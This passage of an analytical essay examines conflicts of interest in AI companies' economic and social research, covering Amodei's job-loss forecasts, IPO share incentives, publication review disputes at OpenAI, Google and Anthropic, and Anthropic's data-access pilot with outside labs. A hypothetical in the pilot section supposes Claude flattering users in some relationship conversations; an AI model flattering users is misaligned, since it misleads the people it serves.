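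Readers of the same document can disagree about which way a company's account is slanted. Hindustan Times emphasised the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. The commentator thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had played down the danger to sound more like a normal business.

### Amodei's predictions and his economists' findings

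In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that within one to five years, half of entry-level office jobs could disappear because of AI and the unemployment rate could reach 10% to 20%. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how his message changed after that. In January 2026, Amodei described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". In May 2026, he was more hopeful and invoked the Jevons paradox, in which using something more efficiently makes people use more of it in total. In June, he suggested that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

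His hopeful example was a job in which AI does 90% of the work. People do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. Employment then stays the same only if customers buy ten times as much. Under the elasticity formula used earlier for the three property managers:

jobs afterwards ÷ jobs before = 10^(elasticity − 1)

With an elasticity of 0.5, about 68% of the jobs disappear. The same example can therefore support either his May message or his June message, depending on how elastic demand is.

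McCrory published an essay in July 2026 that drew on 18 months of research at Anthropic. He saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. He did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later.

The two men disagree less than Lichtenberg's title suggests. McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027, while Amodei's five-year forecast runs to May 2030. If unemployment is still 4.2% in July 2027, it would have to rise by 5.8 percentage points in 34 months to reach 10%, Amodei's lower figure. Only the most extreme of Anthropic's three scenarios reaches 10% by 2030, and none comes close to Amodei's upper figure of 20%. Brown reports that Korinek told Axios the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading.

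Lichtenberg argues that if AI were replacing entry-level staff at the pace Amodei describes, McCrory's data should already show it. That claim is too strong, because unemployment by occupation leaves out graduates who have never had a job. McCrory's earlier paper with Massenkoff found signs of slower hiring among young people in exposed occupations. McCrory's data are good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but they don't rule out what Amodei expects later.

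The disagreement suggests that Anthropic's economists aren't simply repeating their chief executive. The conflict of interest could still affect their findings, because a calm labour market is also a convenient result for a company that sells automation. A better check is whether outsiders find the same thing. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, writing for Brookings, found no pattern of rising AI exposure among unemployed people in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Anyone can repeat that kind of analysis with public data, so readers have to take less on trust with McCrory's claim about unemployment than with a claim based on Claude conversations.

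### Shares, prospectuses and advertisements

The financial stakes grew much larger when Anthropic's shares began trading. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, cites reports that the holdings of about 5,300 employees total $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, but early staff own far more than recent ones. Options granted by the end of 2023 let employees buy shares for an average of 52 cents, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, and the shares sold for $83 in the offering.

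Anthropic does not disclose how much of the company most individuals own, so outsiders can't tell how much its economists have at stake. Those who joined in 2026, such as Korinek, probably own much less than the average.

Staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company's 2026 results. A researcher who began with $5 million in shares and sold a tenth would still have $4.5 million in shares and lose $450,000 if the price fell by 10%. One paper about employment is very unlikely to move the price that much. The shares may influence research more by giving staff a reason to believe that the company will do well and that its success is good for the world.

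In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic also mentions the Economic Index and says its researchers build models "to predict the possible future impact of AI", although Korinek and his co-authors had presented their scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company cites an outside estimate that AI would have a global economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031 and calls it probably too low. Its economists, by contrast, had avoided saying which of their own scenarios was likely.

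Ordinary shareholders can't easily put pressure on Anthropic's research, because the company's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). But the researchers still depend on those founders, who own a great deal of stock themselves. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledge isn't binding.

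Google owns about 14% of Anthropic (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026), a stake The Tech Portal values at more than $100 billion. Google DeepMind's economists therefore work for a company that profits when its competitor Anthropic does well, so they aren't fully independent critics of Anthropic's research. OpenAI is likely to face similar pressures soon. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*, 2026) and expects to be ready in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

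A change in how a company earns money can also change which findings are inconvenient for it. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In a New York Times essay to explain her resignation, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that she had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, and felt that it had "stopped asking the questions I’d joined to help answer".

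Hitzig worries that advertisers could manipulate people using what they have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, though she does not consider advertising immoral. OpenAI promised to label advertisements clearly and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules, but thought the company would later have strong incentives to override them. She proposed three alternatives: charging businesses more to subsidise free users, giving an independent board binding power over the use of personal data, or putting the data under the control of a trust or cooperative.

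In OpenAI's own trial, people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes for loneliness and dependence. An extra hour of use by a free user mostly costs OpenAI money, but advertising can make that hour profitable. This makes it more awkward for the company to publish or act on a study suggesting that people should talk to ChatGPT less.

Hitzig's essay is one former employee's judgement, and doesn't show that OpenAI has cancelled any particular study. She later joined Anthropic, which says it will never put advertisements in Claude, so she now has an interest in the comparison too, though she made the argument before taking that job.

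### Evidence that funding changes results

Medicine has the best evidence that sponsors can affect research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Cochrane, known for careful reviews of medical evidence, published the review.

| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
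|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means about 64 of 100 industry-sponsored studies do. The evidence is of moderate quality for effectiveness and low quality for conclusions. The result for harms is too uncertain to support any claim.

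The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks can't explain the difference in results. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for openness in medical research, says sponsors can influence a study by framing the question and selectively reporting favourable results, among other ways. Companies may also pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce part of the gap without any bias.

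The ratio of 1.27 can't be applied to AI companies. In a drug trial, the result that favours the sponsor is fairly clear, but an AI company might gain from either high or low job losses. Medicine also has many independent studies of similar products, while few outsiders can repeat a study of Claude or ChatGPT conversations. As in medicine, though, a study can pass the usual quality checks and still favour its sponsor, and readers should check whether the conclusions match the results.

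Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for a similar influence on which questions AI research addresses. Their study for the AI Disclosures Project covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, including 1,178 on safety and reliability. The papers came from six American universities and five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas the researchers considered high-risk, such as medicine, persuasion and misinformation.

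Universities published little on these subjects either. Their figure was 6%, and they don't sell chatbots, which weakens the argument that profit explains the neglect. Limited access to data may be part of the reason, since outsiders can't easily study how people use a product.

When each paper is counted by its share of authors from an institution, companies published 24 papers on accuracy, a subject that includes invented facts and coding errors. That was 1.6% of their output, compared with 0.8% at universities. Misinformation accounted for 0.5% of output at companies and 1.5% at universities. This is what one would expect from commercial incentives, because customers complain about wrong answers, while misinformation often harms people who aren't customers. But the companies' misinformation figure is based on only eight papers.

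Strauss and colleagues searched for papers by words in their titles and abstracts, so they could have missed studies that used different terms. They had no category for employment, and their data end before OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use and Anthropic's study of disempowerment. They also criticised Anthropic for studying app users but not business customers, a gap that the Economic Index has since partly filled. Their analysis is a reasonable warning about which harms companies neglect, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the economists' findings are right.

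### What the companies can say in their defence

The companies have published findings that make them look bad. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, Anthropic's Claude came first and OpenAI's own GPT-5 did clearly worse. Anthropic reported that programmers learned less with an AI assistant and that users liked many of the conversations that could disempower them. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, nearly all the gains go to the owners of capital, and The State of AI points out that Anthropic published those figures itself.

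These examples show that the teams can publish bad news, but not how often they do. A company might release nine embarrassing results and withhold another that would have driven away a major customer. Readers can't tell from the published work whether this has happened.

The companies can also reply that nobody else could have done much of this research. Only Anthropic could compare 1.5 million Claude conversations, and the public would know less if its staff had not been allowed to study them. Strauss and colleagues see this exclusive access as a problem, because the companies with the best data also have the least incentive to publicise harm. Both points are right. A study by a researcher with a conflict of interest is usually better than no study, but it is much more convincing when someone without the conflict can check it.

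McCrory wants his team to clarify what he called the "public benefit versus commercial trade-offs" in Anthropic's decisions. He hopes to steer AI towards helping workers, drawing on directed technical change, the theory that people can choose the direction of innovation. He also told the Harvard audience that the research should help society make choices that Anthropic shouldn't make alone.

McCrory said openly that he expects AI to widen inequality because better-paid and more skilled people are the main ones adopting it.

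Steering AI toward helping workers instead of replacing them would be a hard test of Anthropic's intentions because it could mean giving up sales. In the August 2025 data, most business use through the company's API was automation. If McCrory's team recommended such a change and Anthropic accepted it at a measurable cost, that would be much stronger evidence of the team's influence than a promise to weigh the public interest.

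## Company control over what is published

Most companies that do research have a publication review, in which they approve, change, delay or stop their employees' research before release. They often have good reasons for this. A paper on how people use a chatbot could expose a customer's plans or a user's illness, or it could be wrong. But a conflict of interest also gives a company a reason to hold back an unwelcome finding, and review lets it do so. Outsiders can't see a paper that was stopped, so they can't tell whether the company had a good reason for stopping it.

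### How review can change research

Suppose an economist at an AI company finds that firms using its chatbot hire 10% fewer junior bookkeepers. She needs approval to publish, so she sends the draft to her manager, a lawyer and the policy staff. They might ask for more checks and delay the paper from March to September, after a legislature has voted on a bill about AI and jobs. They might keep the number but change the title from "AI reduces junior hiring" to "How AI is changing bookkeeping teams". They might also refuse to approve the paper, or let her publish it only if she removes the company's name.

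A manager could avoid an argument over publishing a researcher's study, without anyone refusing to publish it, by moving her to a study of how much time AI saves scientists. A colleague who saw this happen may decide not to propose a study of junior lawyers similar to the one she left.

Self-censorship of this kind is hard to detect even from inside the company. If reviewers refuse a third of critical papers one year and none the next, they may have become more tolerant, or the researchers may have stopped writing critical papers. A company could therefore truthfully say it has never blocked a study and still be a difficult place to do research.

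Some evidence suggests that people in the industry adjust what they say about jobs. Sun (2026), in the New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, reports that sources in the technology industry generally expressed more extreme worries in private and became optimists once the microphone was on. Their caution with a journalist doesn't show that they also change their research.

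### What the companies disclose about their rules

None of the three companies appears to publish its full rules for reviewing research, or the number of papers its reviewers delay, change or refuse.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published, but to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. Economic research for policymakers seems to belong to the kind it expected to become more important to share. Miles Brundage says he helped draft several versions of the company's publication policies, but their text isn't public.

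OpenAI publishes a policy on raising concerns, and since April 2024 employees have had an anonymous hotline for reporting possible violations of the law or of company policy. The company distinguishes such reports from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements forbid except where the law protects the disclosure. The policy gives little help to an economist whose estimate of job losses is unwelcome, because holding back the estimate probably breaks no law and the usage data behind it may well be confidential.

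More is known about Google's rules, mostly because of disputes and leaks. In 2020 its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that reviewers needed two weeks with a paper before it went to a conference. Google DeepMind has confirmed that it updated its publication policies more recently, but it has not released them. Readers can learn from the DeepMind Institute's disclaimer whose opinions an essay expresses, but not who approved it or whether the editors rejected another essay because Google disliked it.

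Anthropic seems to have disclosed the least about how it reviews its employees' economic and social research. It has described in detail the privacy checks on results from Claude conversations, but those checks don't address whether a finding is too embarrassing to publish.

### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. The sources said the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. WIRED named only one of the people who left, Tom Cunningham. He was used to doing research inside a company, since he had worked as an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, according to his METR staff profile.

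According to WIRED's sources, Cunningham wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. He declined to comment to WIRED. In its summary, Gizmodo said he wrote that the team was essentially acting as the company's advocacy arm. That is a stronger claim, because a team can face a tension between two roles and still do both.

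The best document in the case is a memo that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff after Cunningham left, and which WIRED obtained. Kwon wrote that he didn't want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but argued that a company that puts AI into the world is also expected to take responsibility for the results, and should build solutions as well as point out problems. OpenAI's spokesperson told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Ronnie Chatterji, and that the team studies possible disruption as well as benefits. That answer does not address whether anyone had stopped a paper.

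Kwon's principle could delay a lot of research, even though it sounds reasonable. An economist can measure a fall in junior hiring in a few months, but governments may need ten years to work out what to do about it. They are more likely to start if they have seen the measurement.

Sun's essay, published in April 2026, contains more specific allegations. Multiple sources told Sun that Chris Lehane, a veteran lobbyist who joined OpenAI in April 2024, and his team "appeared to deprioritize" projects that could produce unflattering results. They included studies of:

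- AI's effects on the environment
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
- differences in use between cities and the countryside
- how ChatGPT guides people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

An anonymous employee who had worked with Lehane said that whenever someone wrote a paper about a negative aspect of AI, Lehane would reply that OpenAI wouldn't release anything about a problem until it had a solution. If that is accurate, OpenAI held back finished papers as well as choosing different projects.

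Lehane told Sun on the record that he wanted the economists on the global affairs team to inform policy, not do "niche" academic work. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he said. He also said the economists worked in the department that handles OpenAI's relations with governments, as the company's web pages also suggest.

Lehane's distinction explains some items on the list better than others. Long-run forecasting is speculative, so a policy department could sensibly leave it to others. But studies of who uses ChatGPT in rural areas, or of the career advice it gives teenagers, are highly applied, and school systems and employment offices could use the results immediately.

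OpenAI did publish a finding on gender in its 2025 paper on how people use ChatGPT. Among users whose names suggest a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, so the gap had closed by the time the company published. The project that Sun's sources describe may have been about a different question, such as whether men and women use ChatGPT for different work. The subject may also have become easier to publish once the result was favorable.

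In *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on the essay, Saunders says that Lehane "killed or sidelined" the five studies, and reads Sun as suggesting that OpenAI produced long-run forecasts and then withheld them. Sun doesn't say that; the essay describes projects that lost priority, which can happen before anyone has collected data. If OpenAI dropped the projects before they produced results, it has no findings from them to withhold from the public.

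Saunders is more convincing about incentives. A company gets more out of a meeting with officials if it brings a tidy proposal than if it brings an ambiguous finding, so OpenAI would have reason to publish solutions first even if nobody there wanted to hide anything.

Kwon's memo, the anonymous employee's account and Lehane's preference for useful research all suggest that OpenAI wants to present problems together with answers. The company does discuss some downsides publicly. In April 2026, for example, it published a white paper that warned about wealth and power concentrating in firms like itself and suggested remedies such as higher taxes on corporations and capital gains. But when Sun asked for examples of specific legislation that OpenAI supported, its spokesperson gave none.

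WIRED and Sun may have shared some sources, so their two articles are weaker confirmation than two independent accounts would be. Sun's essay involved interviews with more than 50 people over two and a half months, according to *notes on AI, labor, and China*, a post in Sun's newsletter, jasmi.news, but few of them can have known what happened inside one small team.

### What OpenAI's economists have published since

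Many unfavorable findings published after these reports would weaken the allegations. OpenAI's economists have kept publishing, but their 2026 work is hard to classify as favorable or unfavorable.

In June, Chatterji told central bankers that the newest models matched or beat professionals on about 80% of the office tasks OpenAI had tested. ECO reports that he was careful to say the figure covers selected tasks and not whole occupations. That limit makes the figure less alarming for office workers and less useful to OpenAI's sales staff as advertising.

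A study from November is plainly favourable to OpenAI. The economists examined how more than 1,800 researchers used ChatGPT in a summer pilot, and those surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. OpenAI announced the result alongside plans to give more scientists free access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time*. People are poor at estimating how long work would have taken them if they had done it differently, so a controlled experiment is needed to support the estimate.

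The most damaging published evidence about OpenAI's products came earlier. The 2023 exposure scores came out before Lehane joined, and GDPval appeared in September 2025, the month Cunningham left. GDPval shows that the company would publish a result in which Anthropic's model beat its own. That is little evidence that it would publish findings about job losses, because a second-place result still shows that its model can do work such as writing legal briefs.

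### Brundage, and the risks of speaking out

Brundage's account of why he left OpenAI in 2024 is the best testimony about the company's review because he gave it under his own name. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and people were reviewing its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He added that some constraints are reasonable in industry, but that for him they had "become too much".

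He gives other reasons for leaving. He wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry, and he thought he had already told executives and the board most of what they needed to hear. He also wanted to be less biased, and admits that his work at OpenAI had probably contained some bias. He doesn't say which reason mattered most. He names no paper that OpenAI refused, and he still recommends the company as a place to work. He complains about how much he could publish, but doesn't claim that reviewers objected to bad news in particular.

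A company can also react after publication. In covering Brundage's departure, Fortune recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had berated Helen Toner, then a board member, over a paper she co-wrote that implicitly criticised the company. Toner worked at Georgetown University, so OpenAI had no right to review the paper. Employees who heard about the incident might still have become more cautious in their own drafts.

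The most serious recent dispute involved three safety researchers rather than economists. By early October 2026, OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising concerns. The three say they had pressed for more cooperation with outsiders on safety, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled.

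Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the information was. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The companies have the same control over most findings from usage data.

The firings may affect economists too, because researchers who don't know where the limits are tend to stay well inside them. In a letter to the board, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a broader warning from Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research before Chatterji. She told employees at AI companies that their employer can fire them at any moment and go back on its commitments about how it will use their research. She didn't mention any economic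 study.

### Google

The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper is the best documented case at any of the three companies. Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google Research, which was then separate from DeepMind. In 2020 she and six co-authors, some of them at universities, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including the energy used to train them, the prejudices they learn from internet text, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding.

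Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says the company fired her.

Dean defended the decision in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper only a day before the deadline, and that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Academic reviewers normally ask for a few more references when a draft has such gaps, though the criticisms may be fair. Nicolas Le Roux, a former Google researcher, said that the company had checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review.

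"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was published in March 2021, so outsiders can judge the research for themselves. It lists four authors, one under a thinly disguised name. According to the acknowledgements, there were seven authors, but some had to remove their names at their employer's request. The paper passed a conference's peer review and became one of the most cited works on language models. Google couldn't stop its publication because some of the authors worked elsewhere.

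Reuters soon found documents showing that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race or politics. In one case, a manager told researchers working on a paper about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide the real challenges. An earlier draft had mentioned YouTube, but the researchers removed all references to Google products. The final version therefore discussed the risks of recommending videos without mentioning that Google runs the largest service that does so.

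Google DeepMind's newer restrictions, by contrast, are mainly meant to stop competitors from copying valuable ideas. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that the company had introduced a stricter vetting process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some of the researchers also said the company had held back research that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and that its teams could still do so under the new policies.

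The article doesn't mention economists, and Google DeepMind had hired few of them by then. An embargo designed to protect engineering secrets would suit their work badly. In the Stanford payroll study, the employment gap for young people in exposed jobs widened from 15% to 19% in eleven months, so a six-month delay would have made the published figure about two percentage points too low. A delay would matter less to economists who write about policies for a future with AGI, and they have fewer results that could reflect badly on Gemini. No public complaint from them about publication has come to light, but the group is very new.

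### Anthropic

Ganguli spoke on the record to The Verge about "inconvenient truths", but his team's published work is better evidence. Sun thinks Anthropic's research teams seem less afraid than OpenAI's to show the bad alongside the good, and mentions the studies of disempowerment and of learning to code.

Saunders accepts the contrast but points out that publishing bad results is part of Anthropic's brand. A paper showing that some users regret following Claude's advice makes the company look honest and probably drives away few customers. A harder test would be a finding that hurts sales without making Anthropic look like a responsible company. For example, its economists might find that most businesses that automate work with Claude save no money.

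Senior Anthropic staff are involved in some of the research. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark are co-authors of the first Economic Index paper, as is Sarah Heck, who now runs the policy department. Later Index reports thank executives and policy staff for their help. These acknowledgements show that people responsible for the company's reputation saw the reports before the public did, but not that anyone had a veto. A policy specialist may have corrected a sentence about labour law, or merely read the draft. Their early access makes it more important for Anthropic to explain what such readers may change.

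Some people cite Mrinank Sharma's resignation as evidence that Anthropic suppresses research. Sharma led a safeguards team and the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations. In his resignation letter, which he posted on X on 9 February 2026, he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He added that inside the organisation "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

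That is a serious thing to write about an employer, but Sharma also says it about himself and about society in general. He gives no example of a decision he disagreed with and mentions no blocked paper, altered result or reviewer. He writes with pride about his projects, including the last one, on how AI assistants could distort people's humanity.

The timing also counts against suppression in Sharma's case. Less than two weeks before his letter, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, whose alarming estimates would have made it an obvious choice if the company had wanted to stop one of his papers. The letter is reasonable evidence that a senior researcher felt pressure at Anthropic, but it shows almost nothing about how the company reviews publications.

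### What missing papers can show

Readers can't work out from a company's published papers how many unfavourable ones it has withheld. Suppose a team finishes 20 studies, 10 of them unfavourable to the company, and company reviewers block 5 of those. The team then publishes 10 favourable studies and 5 unfavourable ones. A second team that faced no interference could publish the same numbers after finishing only 15 studies.

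A short list of publications is also weak evidence of suppression. A study by Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago and colleagues found that AI researchers who move permanently from universities to industry publish fewer papers and file more patents, according to Exame. The magazine adds that company researchers tend to spend less time on large social questions and more on narrow ones, such as how to design auctions for advertisements. Researchers may publish less because their employer gives them other work. Suppression would be a more likely explanation if the only work they stopped publishing was unfavourable to the company.

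Complaints from departing staff help, but how much they help depends on how often people would complain anyway. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% suspicion that a company suppresses unwelcome economics, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that in any year there is a 40% chance that a researcher leaves and complains about publishing if the suspicion is true, and a 10% chance if it is false, since people also fall out over quality and credit. Then:

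odds after a complaint = 1/4 × (0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 1, or a 50% chance

odds after a year without one = 1/4 × (0.6 ÷ 0.9) = 1/6, or about a 14% chance

The probabilities are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. One complaint should change a reader's mind a good deal, while a year without complaints should change it only slightly. Google DeepMind's economists have gone only a short time without complaining, so their silence is weak evidence. A second complaint about OpenAI should count for less than the first if it comes from the same people.

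Some observations would separate suppression from a simple lack of results more clearly:

| What outsiders can watch | If the company holds findings back | If there was little to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A statistic the company publishes regularly | It stops soon after turning unfavourable | It continues, or stops together with favourable ones |
| The time between the last data and publication | It is longer for unfavourable findings | It is similar for both |
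| A researcher who leaves | They soon publish similar work elsewhere, with clear results | They drop the subject or find nothing |
| A study the company has announced | It vanishes without explanation | The company reports that the result was unclear |
| Surveys by outsiders on the same question | They find a large effect | They find little |

Outsiders could start on the second row now, because most papers state when their data end. They would need dozens of papers to see a pattern, and would have to compare similar studies, since surveys take less time to analyse than payroll records. The method also misses unpublished papers.

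Only Gebru's case clearly passes a test of this kind, because anyone can read the disputed paper. Kwon's memo and Lehane's words are good evidence that OpenAI chooses and times its economic research partly for its usefulness in policy debates. The claim that it also blocked finished papers depends on anonymous sources. A draft, a title or a named author would make that claim much stronger. So would an independent study of one of Sun's five subjects that found a large effect, though OpenAI might not have known about that effect.

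Saunders compares the OpenAI case to failed drug trials, which posed the same problem in medicine. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling patients. Anyone can then count the registered trials that never reported a result. An AI company could similarly list each economic study when it begins, with the research question and the date data collection is expected to end. If the list would reveal commercial plans, the company could release it a year late. If it had published, for instance, 12 of 15 studies on productivity but only 2 of 10 on job losses, it would still have to explain the difference.

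## Degrees of independence and outside access to data

The property manager who inspects her own building for damp could hire a surveyor instead. The owner would learn more, but perhaps not much more if the manager chooses the rooms, pays the bill and edits the report. Studies of AI by outside researchers raise similar problems, and five questions help to show how independent one is:

1. Who chooses the question?
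2. Who holds the data?
3. Who pays?
4. Who can stop publication?
5. Who can check the result?

For most in-house research on usage data, the answer to the first four questions is the company, and hardly anyone outside it can check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to give outsiders access, on quite different terms.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with three groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them through Anthropic Insights on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, while METR studied Claude Code. Anthropic believes these are the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data.

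Anthropic chose groups that had expertise it lacked and that it already knew and trusted to cope with the problems of a pilot. That was sensible for a first attempt, though a group with a worse relationship with the company might have asked harder questions.

Anthropic's researchers helped each group phrase its questions in a form the tool could use. Lawyers and privacy staff then approved the final list. Anthropic paid for the runs, and its staff checked the name and description of every cluster of conversations before handing over the results. The groups had about 60 days to write a first draft, which Anthropic checked. Anthropic says it asked for some corrections, and that these were about how the drafts described its tool.

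The Stanford lab found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. But in nearly three quarters of conversations the user set the direction, and users usually adapted what Claude wrote. A baker who asks for a letter to her landlord and then rewrites half of it would fit both findings, so the finding about delegation doesn't show that people are handing over important decisions.

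In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Claude may have been warmer because those users were already cheerful, and the tool's accuracy on questions about feelings is unproven.

METR compared how long tasks took with Claude Code to Claude's guesses of how long they would have taken without AI. The sample spanned the release of a new model, and METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time. Claude's guesses correlated with real times from an earlier study of developers, but a correlation doesn't show whether guesses are consistently too long or too short. If Claude guessed 2, 4 and 8 hours for tasks that take 1, 2 and 4, the correlation would be perfect even though every guess was double the real time. A task that AI cut from an hour to 30 minutes would then seem to go four times as fast, not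 twice. Comparing two models avoids most of this problem, provided that Claude makes the same error for both.

When Anthropic described the pilot in August, the three studies had taken half a year. Only Stanford had finished its full paper, and the other two studies had only early results. Anthropic says the work was slow for an AI company and took a lot of resources, and it hasn't decided how far it can expand the programme.

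### How much Anthropic could still change

The contracts let Anthropic review the work for users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the groups may publish whatever they find, even if it is inconvenient for the company. Under Anthropic's privacy rules, an unflattering finding isn't a privacy harm. The example given in the rules is a finding that many users want advice on cheating on their partners.

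Before handing over the results, Anthropic altered or removed a small part of them:

| Research group | Groups of conversations altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures leave out the badly worded question that Anthropic withdrew completely. Anthropic says that the redactions covered descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, and that it told the researchers which groups it had changed and why.

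Redactions on this scale hardly affect findings about common behaviour and matter most to someone studying misuse. Suppose that 4.28% of conversations were missing altogether and that 20% of the rest were about legal problems. The true share would be between 19.1% and 23.4%, depending on what was missing. But if 0.1% of the visible conversations involved misuse, the true share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 4.4%.

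A company has the most room to interfere with research when it objects on grounds of accuracy. Suppose a research team writes that Claude flattered users in 8% of conversations about relationships. Anthropic could correctly object that nobody has validated the tool for judging Claude's behaviour. But the same objection applies to a finding that Claude was honest in 92% of conversations. If reviewers objected to four of five unflattering results and none of five flattering ones, the published record would be biased even if every correction was justified.

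Anthropic could largely settle this doubt by publishing its correction requests. Outsiders could then check whether it is as strict with favorable findings as with unfavorable ones.

"Confidential information" could also cover a lot, because a company has wide discretion over what it keeps secret. The pilot reported shares of conversations, which reveal little about the business. An economist might want to know how many accountants pay for Claude, or how many cancel after a month. Those figures would be better evidence of AI's effect on accountancy than a list of popular tasks, but any company would want to hide them from competitors.

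There is no sign that Anthropic used either ground to suppress a finding. Its Societal Impacts team, not its lawyers or public-relations staff, made the final decision on which data to share. The team has a scientific reputation to protect, though its members are Anthropic employees.

### Grants and residencies

Anthropic also funds outside research that does not use its conversation data. According to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic initiative will fund research into the economic impact of AI* (2025), its Economic Futures Program, which began in June 2025, offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 and $5,000 in Claude credits for studies that take less than six months. That deadline suits surveys and small experiments but rules out longer studies, such as following trainee paralegals for three years to find out whether they still become good lawyers.

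OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange offers more money and some data. In its call for proposals, OpenAI (2026) promises each project $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, or $70,000 over six months. Researchers can use approved usage data after signing a confidentiality agreement, but OpenAI will never share conversations. The researchers or their assistants, not OpenAI's staff, must do the analysis.

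Some of the suggested topics are awkward for OpenAI, such as which workers AI displaces, who isn't benefiting from it, and whether it makes businesses too dependent on a few platforms. But OpenAI judges proposals partly by how well they fit its economists' priorities, and it says on the application form that it may follow up with applicants whose proposals fit.

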